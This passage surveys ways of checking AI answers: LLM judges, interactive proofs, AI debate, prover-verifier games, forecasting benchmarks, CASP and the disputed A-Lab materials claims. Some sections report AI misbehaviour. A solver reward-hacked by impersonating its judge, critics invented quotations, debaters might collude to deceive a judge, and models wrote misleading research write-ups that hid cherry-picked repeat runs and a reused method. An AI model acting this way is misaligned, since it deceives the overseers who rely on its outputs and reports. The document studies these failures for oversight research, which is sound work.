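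FUSE assumes that more than half of its judges are better than chance, and that its choice of pass marks has removed most of the dependence between them. High variation in the ratios proves that some dependence remains, but some can remain even when variation is low. The method also can't be used to determine what the judges agree about. If they all responded to how well an answer is written, and their errors were independent among equally well-written answers, they would pass the test for dependence, and FUSE would measure how accurately they recognise good writing.

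### The No-Data Algorithm

de Wynter (2025), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, tests a single judge by challenging it, an approach based on interactive proofs. It requires a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria that determine the right label. For a string of zeros and ones, the criteria might be whether the number of ones is even and whether there are more than five of them. The judge claims to know how the criteria combine into a label.

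In each round, the judge produces a second example that is supposed to be similar to the first, along with a label. It can't change them afterwards. The verifier then checks, at random, either whether the parts of the two examples match on every criterion or whether they give the same results on the rubric as a whole. A judge that doesn't know the labelling can prepare for one check but not both. De Wynter proves that such a judge passes all r rounds with probability (1/4)ʳ, or one in 64 for three rounds.

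In a realistic test, GPT-4.1 graded chatbot replies in West Frisian, a language with very little labelled data. Another copy of GPT-4.1, with a different prompt, acted as the verifier. With the intended rubric, the judge passed the challenges for 86–88% of the replies, and native speakers' labels showed that its verdicts were right 76% of the time. With a rubric for a different task, it passed about 1%, and its accuracy was close to that of guessing. So the pass rate did separate a task that the judge could do from one that it couldn't. (The test wasn't entirely free of data, because de Wynter had used labelled cases to choose the prompts.)

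However, the pass rate is not an estimate of accuracy. In an experiment with strings of zeros and ones, a simple program called a decision tree passed every challenge, but only 62% of its labels were correct. In the theory, a judge that gives a wrong label counts as "lying" and will therefore fail the challenges, but this program could produce suitable examples even when its labels were wrong.

The guarantee also covers only the criteria in the rubric, as de Wynter stresses. The criteria for West Frisian replies include using the right language and making no syntax errors. For a proof of an open conjecture, the main criterion is that every step follows from the earlier ones, and a verifier that could apply this criterion reliably would make the judge unnecessary.

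### What a few true labels add

With some true labels, developers can measure a judge's accuracy instead of making assumptions about it, and can learn how to combine several judges. Logistic regression gives each judge's score a weight, adds up the weighted scores and converts the total into a probability that the answer is correct. It uses the weights that best fit the labelled answers. A small labelled sample can mislead, though. In the FUSE results, the regression with labels did worse than a plain average of the judges' scores on the small Llama model's GPQA answers.

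Expert labels can correct the judge's bias when the goal is to estimate how often a model is right. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of a model's 10,000 answers. Experts then grade a random sample of 200 more answers and accept 60% of them, while the judge accepts 72% of the same sample. The judge's acceptance rate is about 12 points too high, and subtracting this from 70% gives a corrected estimate of about 58%.

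*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the judge's error rates to estimate the share of a model's answers that are right. If a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and it accepts 60% of a model's answers, then the share x that is right satisfies 0.9x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.6, which gives x = 50%. The error rates have to be correct for the model being judged, and a judge that favors its own answers will accept a larger share of wrong answers when it grades itself.

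Without correction for its errors, a judge can rank better models below worse ones. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers serve as the key. Two stronger models get the same 80 right. The key is wrong on the other 20, so models gain points there only by answering wrongly. The first model gets 10 of those 20 right and scores 90, while the second gets 15 right and scores only 85, though it is the better model.

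Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that any such correction, if it gives unbiased estimates, can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. This limit holds however many answers the judge grades. They also show that if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers, ρ² is at most 1/2, so using the judge saves at most half of the labels.

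Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, and a judge rejects all 20 wrong answers but also 20 right ones. The judge then makes as many mistakes as the model, and half of its rejections are mistaken. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the answers' actual correctness, ρ², is 0.375, so using this judge would reduce the number of labels needed by only three eighths, even though it never accepts a wrong answer.

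In experiments on a general knowledge exam and on chatbot comparisons, the possible savings were often much smaller than half. They exceeded half only when strong judges graded a far weaker model, or when a judge graded a somewhat weaker model and gave probabilities instead of plain verdicts. High agreement with experts does not guarantee any saving. If 95% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time, but its verdicts don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

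All of this assumes that each answer has one true label. When experts disagree on principle, developers usually merge their ratings into a single label and choose the judge that matches it best. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) shows that a judge chosen this way can perform up to 34% worse than one chosen by methods that allow for the disagreement.

The limit is looser for better judges. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges could save up to three quarters of the labels, and one that makes a tenth as many could save up to 95%. Judges can be that much better when judging an answer is far easier than producing it, as it is for answers that come with a certificate. But a short program can usually check those answers without a judge model.

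## Can a weak checker test a stronger solver by questioning it?

A judge that can't solve a problem has trouble grading a finished answer to it, but it may do better if it can ask the solver questions. Suppose someone who can't tell red from green holds two balls, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The holder hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks, "Did I swap them?" If the colours differ, the friend can answer correctly every time. If the balls are identical, the friend can only guess, and has about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row.

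In an interactive proof, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, a fast checker questions a solver, using coin tosses to choose its questions. An honest solver can convince the checker of a true claim, but even a solver with unlimited computing power has only a small chance of convincing it of a false one. Without the coin tosses, the solver could predict every question and write down all its answers in advance, so the exchange would be no more powerful than an ordinary certificate.

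### Checking a sum without adding it up

The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1990, tests a claim about the sum of a polynomial's values over all inputs made of 0s and 1s. For example, the polynomial g(x, y) = xy + 2x takes the values 0, 0, 2 and 3 on its four such inputs, so the sum is 5. A polynomial with 50 variables has about a quadrillion such inputs, too many for a weak checker to add up their values.

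The arithmetic uses only remainders modulo 101, so the checker has 101 numbers to choose from.

1. The solver claims that the sum is 5.
2. It adds up g over y only, leaving x open, and sends the result: g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 2X + 3X = 5X.
3. The checker tests that the values of 5X at 0 and 1 add up to 5, which they do. It then picks a random number, say 3. If 5X is right, g(3, 0) + g(3, 1) must equal 15.
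4. The solver sends g(3, Y) = 3Y + 6.
5. The checker tests that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 15, and 6 + 9 does. It picks another random number, say 10, for which 3Y + 6 gives 36.
6. The checker now evaluates g once for itself. Since g(3, 10) = 30 + 6 = 36, it accepts.

Suppose the solver claims instead that the sum is 6. Sending 5X would expose the false claim at once, so it has to send something else, such as 6X. Because the modulus, 101, is prime, two different lines meet in at most one point, and 6X equals 5X only at X = 0. If the checker picks 0, the solver can answer honestly from then on and the false claim goes undetected. If the checker picks 3, the solver has to defend a new false claim, that g(3, 0) + g(3, 1) = 18. It might send 4Y + 7, which agrees with the true line, 3Y + 6, only at Y = 100. The solver has at most one chance in 101 of escaping detection in each of the two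 rounds, so a false claim survives with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%.

If g has v variables, none raised to a power above d, and the arithmetic is done modulo a prime p, the chance that the checker accepts a false claim is at most vd/p. With 50 variables, no power above 2 and a modulus near 2⁶¹, that is less than one in ten quadrillion, and the checker still evaluates g only once. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) checks the protocol in the proof assistant Isabelle, so we don't have to rely on a written proof alone.

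### IP = PSPACE

Arithmetic can express logic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "a and b" becomes ab, and "not a" becomes 1 − a. Adding up the resulting expression over all settings of the variables counts the settings that make it true. A solver can therefore use sum-check, with a large enough modulus, to show that no setting makes it true. The 200-terabyte proof about colouring the numbers up to 7,825 established a claim of this kind. An interactive version would need only one round for each of the 7,825 variables.

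But this reduces only the checker's work. In general, the solver has to add up values over every setting of the variables, which no computer could do for 7,825 of them.

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. It includes all of NP and coNP, as well as problems such as whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof, as the survey *State of the Art Report* (2023) recounts. The reverse also holds, so IP, the class of problems with interactive proofs, equals PSPACE. A fast checker can therefore verify claims that, as far as anyone knows, it would need exponential time to settle by itself.

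### From sums to arguments

Sum-check works because g is a polynomial, so the checker can evaluate it at 3 even though its inputs were meant to be only 0 or 1. A question like "Is this statistical assumption justified?" isn't a polynomial, so it has no value at 3 and gives the checker no formula to evaluate in the last step. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out another gap. The classical theory treats the checker as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, but people make mistakes.

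In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a substitute for ordinary questions. Two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model judges. Each debater can challenge one part of the other's argument, then a smaller part within it, until the disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle. The judge's decision replaces the final calculation, and the opponent's search for errors replaces the random questions. They proposed debate mainly as a way to train models. If lies are harder to defend than to refute, rewarding models for winning debates should make them more honest.

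If the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge is fast, debate can also settle every problem in PSPACE. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little the judge has to read. Suppose an answer comes from a computation with a million elementary logical steps. The solver writes down the result of every step, and a critic names one that doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the step's number (20 bits), its result and its two inputs (one bit each), for a total of 23 bits. For a computation with a billion steps, the judge would read 33 bits.

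### Flaws that neither debater can find

The critic has to know which step is wrong. But in 2020 Beth Barnes described what are now called obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that nobody can locate.

Take a 617-digit number that is the product of two large secret primes. A solver claims that the number is prime. It divides the possible factors, up to the square root, into 100 ranges and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of the 100 claims is false. A fast test tells the critic that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find the false claim, and the solver doesn't know which it is either. A critic that guesses has one chance in 100. It can't simply insist that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest critic could say the same about a valid argument. (Here the judge could run the fast test too, but most claims have no such test.)

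Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras replied in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computation, no matter how much its opponent uses. This method covers a narrower class of problems, roughly those where the honest debater could work through the whole argument on its own.

Their second reply, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), asks the critic to estimate the probability that each subclaim is true, instead of finding the flaw. The solver then chooses which subclaim to continue with, ideally the one whose estimate is furthest off. If one of 100 subclaims is false and neither side can tell which, the critic can give each of them 99%. The solver can't exploit the one bad estimate because it doesn't know which it is. But 100 independent claims at 99% each have only a 37% chance of all being true, so the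 solver hasn't established its conclusion. An honest solver could fail in the same way, so the guarantee covers only stable arguments, meaning those where small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and the solver says that 66 are and do. If the claim is false, at most 49 are correct and support it, so the solver has misreported at least 17 of the 66. A critic that picks one of the 66 at random has at least a one in four chance of finding a misreported one. If the solver had said 50 instead, a single error could overturn the claim, and the critic might have to check all 50 papers to find it. In that case the critic can show the judge that the argument is too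 sensitive to errors, and the solver loses.

If each paper's correctness is debated in the same way, down to three levels, the critic catches a lie with probability at least (1/4)³, or one in 64. About 190 repetitions give a 95% chance of catching it, while a judge who followed every branch would have to check nearly a million subclaims. Honesty is also the best strategy on each individual question, whereas the 2025 protocol guaranteed this only on average.

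The team proves that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgement only by asking for verdicts. So the objection still holds for arguments whose conclusion depends on every step. In an ordinary mathematical proof, for example, one false step among 99 ruins the proof, so random sampling doesn't reduce the checking needed. Proofs can at least be formalized, unlike long legal or scientific arguments with the same structure.

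### Missing text and missing knowledge

Most early experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges did better at answering questions about such a text with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. Debate helped when the debaters were human, but not when they were GPT-4. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues did find gains with AI debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training models to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training consultants brought no such gain.

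Debate may help the judge in these experiments simply because debaters quote the relevant passages from text the judge can't see. That wouldn't help much with an open problem, where the judge can read everything and still not know the answer. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on tasks without hidden text in 2024, it no longer reliably beat letting the judge answer alone.

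Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated when debate helps. Their judges saw the whole task, either a programming problem or a visual puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 test. One copy of a stronger model proposed an answer, and another copy agreed or disagreed with it. The last column of the table compares debate with consultancy using macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

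| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
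| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

In the three successful pairings, the false accept rate was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than with consultancy. The critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Neither was true in the last two pairings. Without a critic, the small gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that reviewers examined. With a critic, it did so in only 16–31%, and mostly summarised the critic instead. Adding rounds of rebuttal after the first critique made no difference.

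Debate can therefore help a judge that lacks the ability to solve a problem, not just one that lacks access to the text. But a judge can check an objection here that it could never have found itself, because a puzzle comes with worked examples and a program can be traced on a particular input. Five pairings are also a small sample, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

People who lack specialist knowledge gain less. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half began with a false belief about the topic. Participants chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3%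 to 57.6% with debate, and fell slightly with consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is low for a choice between two options. Judging from the percentages, 53 of 92 people ended with the right answer, and random guessing would do at least as well about 9% of the time. Combining people's votes and weighting them by confidence raised accuracy further, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

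The results for AI judges were mixed. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that may be due to chance. These judges already knew most of the answers. Carro and colleagues also instructed them to hold false beliefs, and debate then helped some models but not others. However, a model told to believe something false is a poor substitute for one that doesn't know the answer.

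### What happens when models train on debate

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate as a training method. A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the answers and supplied the reward. The judge never saw the answer key, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

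Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic trained alongside it, the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. That was only slightly higher than the peak of 72.6% without a critic, while training on the answer key reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

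The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the team limited it to 150 words. This limit also makes it harder for the critic to explain a subtle error. When the team weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge.

Wells and colleagues (2026) reported similar behaviour in a research update on the website LessWrong. Their critic sometimes called a solution correct at first, then called it wrong in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The weak judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solver's accuracy kept improving. Debate can therefore train a better solver while making the judge's verdict on any one answer less reliable. Both experiments used mathematics with known answers, and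 nobody has shown that the benefit carries over to questions without known answers.

The theoretical guarantees assume debaters that play well, and training may not produce such debaters. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on the 2025 protocol, using reading-comprehension questions. The solver and the estimator settled into uninformative habits, or the solver exploited the estimator's weaknesses. Guan and Hou blame the training incentives and not just the model's size, but results from a model this small can't confirm that. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why a critic might not learn to argue well. A critic facing a solver that is always right loses every round, however well it argues, so a critic that aims only to minimise its worst-case losses has no reason to argue well.

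The debaters also have to remain opponents. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. This may be a particular concern when both debaters are copies of one model.

### Training solvers to be checkable

Developers can also train a solver to write answers that a weaker checker can follow. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) does this with a game in which the solver is given one of two roles each round. A "helpful" solver is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the checker, and a "sneaky" solver for wrong solutions that convince it. The checker trains on both kinds of solution and learns to tell them apart. The game succeeds if the helpful solver is always right and convincing, and no sneaky solver from the same family of models can get a wrong answer accepted. Success doesn't guarantee that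 the checker would reject wrong answers from a stronger model outside that family.

Solvers trained this way are less accurate than solvers trained only to be correct, a drop known as the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) propose dividing the work between two models. The first is trained only to be correct, and the second, the translator, rewrites the first model's solutions in a form that is easy to check, without changing the answer.

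The checker in these games is itself a trained model, so it can be fooled. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed self-proving models, which instead have to convince a fixed checking algorithm with a proven bound on its errors. These models learn from examples of successful exchanges with the algorithm, or from whether it accepts their own attempts.

For example, a model might claim that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18, and supply the numbers 4 and −5 as evidence. The checker confirms that 18 divides both, and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which is 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. The checker rejects the claim if the answer or the extra numbers are wrong, so a poorly trained model may be useless, but it can't get a wrong answer accepted. However, someone has to design a checker for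 each type of question, and nobody has done this for most of the questions people ask AI.

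## When can an experiment or a later event settle the answer?

No program can check a forecast of next month's unemployment figure today, but the government will publish the figure next month. A chemist who doubts that a predicted compound can exist can try to make it. In both cases, somebody can compare the solver's prediction with the outcome.

The comparison is a fair test only if the solver fixes its prediction before anyone knows the outcome, and states it precisely enough that some outcomes would contradict it. "Tensions will rise" is too vague because it fits almost any year. The outcome also must not be in the solver's training data or within reach of its searches. Otherwise, a model tested on last year's elections may repeat the known results instead of predicting them.

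Someone also has to count the failures. Suppose a swindler writes to 1,024 people, telling half that a share price will rise this week and the other half that it will fall. The next week the swindler writes only to those who got the correct prediction, and again splits them in half. After ten weeks, one person has received ten correct predictions and doesn't know about the other 1,023 people.

### Scoring forecasts after the event

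An election settles who won, but a single result is weak evidence about whether a 70% forecast was accurate. Judging a forecaster takes many resolved questions and a measure such as the Brier score.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, gives AI systems ("bots") and skilled human forecasters the same questions before the events happen. For a yes-or-no question, its head-to-head score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to the outcome that occurred. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave that outcome a probability about 18% lower than the humans did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's scores since the comparisons began.

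| Season | Bots' score per question | Significant win for the pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result for ten pros against the ten best bots is close to a tie, but it doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. Its p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true gap could plausibly be as large as six points in either direction. A gap of 20 points, like the one in 2025, is very unlikely.

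Four of the ten pros still beat every individual bot. The choice of bot also matters a great deal, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A bot's rank against the general public depends on which people are included. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one bot built on Claude came 33rd in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup when ranked against 1,130 people, and also 33rd when ranked against only the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

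Another comparison, ForecastBench, tests AI models against superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 its organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, announced a probable tie in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Their earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had put the gap at 0.017 Brier points and predicted that it would close in November 2026, give or take about a year.

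But the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the newest models have answered entirely different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that organisers test several new AI systems every two weeks, so one will eventually beat the human mark by luck. If 20 slightly weaker systems each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, there would be a 64% chance that at least one succeeded. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the objection is correct. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) also reports that superforecasters led the best AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on questions from prediction markets in April.

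The Metaculus result is better evidence because the bots and people answered the same questions at the same time. It also suggests that the best bots and the best people were nearly tied, so the institute's conclusion is probably about right.

### Predicting protein structures blind

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists can determine the shape in a laboratory, often slowly. Every two years since 1994, an experiment called CASP has tested whether computers can predict it. CASP (2026) describes the procedure:

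1. Laboratories that are about to determine a structure tell the organisers the sequence of amino acids.
2. Research groups submit predicted structures while the laboratory's result is still unpublished.
3. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory structures. They may not compete in the part they assess.

A model cannot have memorised an unpublished structure, but it may have been trained on the structures of related proteins. The organisers therefore look for targets without close relatives in the public databases.

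A common score for a single protein's predicted structure averages four percentages, the shares of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions after a computer has lined up the predicted structure with the true one. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.) If the shares are 70%, 85%, 95% and 100%, the score is 87.5. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4, about as accurate as many laboratory structures.

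In the 2024 round of CASP, more than 100 groups submitted over 120,000 predictions for more than 150 targets. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that the groups did not miss the overall fold of any target in the category for individual protein domains, the compact units that make up a protein. But the same round suggested that progress had levelled off. CASP calls antibodies bound to their targets a "major failure area", and predictions of RNA structures were poor when no similar structure was known. A biologist can rely on this record for an ordinary single protein but not for designing an antibody.

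CASP also tests the accuracy estimates that come with the predictions, and has found that groups' estimates for their own predicted structures are consistently reliable. When no laboratory has examined a protein, this blind test on other proteins gives people a reason to believe the estimate for it.

First results from the 2026 round came out on 30 November. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including antibody complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs and selects among the structures they produce. It did better than its rivals, but its antibody structures may still be too inaccurate to use.

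### The A-Lab and the 41 new materials

An experiment can also produce a sound measurement that somebody then misreads. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, tries to make materials that computers have predicted. Software proposes a recipe, robots mix and heat the powders, and a machine directs X-rays at the product. The X-rays scatter in a pattern that depends on how the atoms are arranged, and AI models interpret the pattern to determine whether the target has formed. In November 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

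Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined each product, including two more the lab had made with human help, and concluded that none was new. They think about two thirds were probably known compounds with a disordered structure. The predictions give each kind of atom its own positions in the crystal, but in real crystals two metals often share positions at random, as sodium and potassium do in a mixed salt. An ordered version might well have been a new compound, but the disordered version was already known. The database that supplied the targets contains no disordered compounds of this kind, so checking a target against it would not have revealed the match.

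Ordering often adds peaks to a crystal's X-ray pattern, but how strongly an atom scatters X-rays depends on how many electrons it has. Two metals with nearly the same number, such as manganese and iron, are hard to tell apart, so the ordered and disordered versions of a crystal may give the same pattern.

Leeman and colleagues also criticise the way the lab tested its claims. Several structures can produce the same pattern, so a good match with the target does not prove that the lab made it. A chemist who wants to make a compound of X, Y and Z should also check whether the unreacted ingredients, or a mixture of known compounds such as XY and YZ, would explain the pattern just as well. Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the lab, had replied to early criticism in December 2023. Chemistry World reported that he accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show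 what an autonomous laboratory could do.

The A-Lab team later reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues confirm 36 of 40 successes and call the other four inconclusive from X-rays alone. They also remove a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. Together, these changes reduce the result from 41 of 58 to 36 of 57. They explain that "novel" meant new to the lab's software, not necessarily new to science, and the paper's title now uses "inorganic materials".

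Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. The corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, but Leeman and colleagues think it may just be a known material. The two groups also disagree about what some samples contain. The claim to have discovered dozens of new materials has not held up, but the claim that robots made most of the target materials has held up better. The evidence for the second claim is the team's own reanalysis, which outside reviewers checked.

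### What happens when people test many hypotheses

An experiment sometimes gives a false positive by chance, even when its result is read correctly. As with other checkers, Bayes' rule implies that a positive result is less likely to be correct when fewer of the hypotheses tested are true. Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10 are true, and the test gives a positive result for 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. On average, it gives 8 true positives and 49.5 false ones, so only about 14% of the positives are true.

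Replication means repeating the test on the hypotheses that passed. If chance errors are independent between experiments, the numbers change quickly.

| Tests passed | True hypotheses left | False hypotheses left | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| Two | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
| Three | 5.1 | 0.1 | 98% |

Replication takes fewer experiments than the first round, about 58 in the second round and nine in the third. But it also discards true hypotheses, nearly half of them by the end.

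Replication is much less useful when the errors have a lasting cause, such as a contaminated chemical or a program that misreads X-ray patterns. Suppose half of the 49.5 false positives have such a cause and pass every test. After a second test, only 20% of the surviving hypotheses are true. After a third test, the share falls to 17%, because each test wrongly rejects some true hypotheses and the third removes few false ones. A replication should therefore use different materials, instruments and analysis where possible.

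A reader who sees only the 58 positives and doesn't know that scientists tested 1,000 hypotheses can't do any of these calculations. AI may make this problem worse. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists to assess hypotheses that models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. The models didn't propose null hypotheses, such as "this drug has no effect", unless someone prompted them to. Such claims have also become rarer in research since ChatGPT appeared, though the timing alone doesn't show that ChatGPT is the cause.

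### Why rerun an experiment that an AI has reported?

An AI that runs its own experiments can also choose which results to report. The research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a method for training language models. It compared their results with those of a recent human method that neither had seen. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and that Fable's method brought no improvement.

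The write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make random variation look like progress. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points above the true mean, even though nothing has improved. During the work, Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left out its own repeats. Both write-ups barely acknowledged the earlier methods the models had drawn on.

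Anyone who read only the write-ups would have believed that both methods worked. Careful reading might not have helped much, because Owen and Bye say the write-ups misled mainly by omission. Rerunning the finished method does help. If the experimenter sets the number of runs in advance and reports the average of all of them, a gain that came from picking the luckiest run will disappear.

Two newer models had probably seen the human method in training, so their results don't show whether they could have invented it themselves. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, but didn't mention this in its write-up. It had also searched the code it was given for the method's abbreviation.

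### More hypotheses than anyone can test

Rerunning a computer experiment may take a few days, but a laboratory experiment often takes far longer. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution can cost almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists and found that 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before, while about 25% had a smaller one. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44% of those surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments. Of the scientists who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its outputs.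 The team recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI, so the figures for all scientists could be lower.

How a larger backlog affects the reliability of results depends on what share of the new hypotheses is true. If AI adds 4,000 hypotheses to the 1,000 in the example and the same share of them is true, 14% of the positives will still be true. If none of the new ones is true, only 3% of the positives will be. Laboratories that can't test every hypothesis will probably also use AI to choose which ones to test. They can check its choices by testing a few more hypotheses picked at random, including some that it ranked low.

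### Answers that no timely observation can settle

A forecast for the year 2100 may be precise, but people who have to act on it now can't wait for the outcome. Rare events, such as a dam failure, cause the same difficulty as they do for aircraft software. Engineers can observe many dams at once, but this helps only if the dams are similar enough.

A forecast can also change what happens. If a model predicts that a bank will collapse and the government rescues the bank in response, its survival doesn't show that the prediction was wrong. More generally, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. A randomised trial can show that a drug helps patients on average, but not whether a particular patient who took it and recovered would have recovered without it.

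A single observation can disprove a claim about every case, but no number of successes can prove it. In 1919 the mathematician George Pólya conjectured that, for any limit above 1, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 up to that limit have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. This is true for every limit up to 906,150,256 but false for 906,150,257.

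## How well do people check AI answers, and when should they trust them?

People check most AI answers only by reading them, not with laboratory experiments or proof assistants. Even experts miss many errors this way.

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how well experts check AI research reports, long surveys of the scientific literature that an AI system writes after searching the web. The team recruited doctoral students who had published in fields such as control theory and public health. Each student proposed six research questions, received AI reports on them, and picked the three they felt most confident they could check. The students then read about 40 sentences from each report and judged whether published work supported each one.

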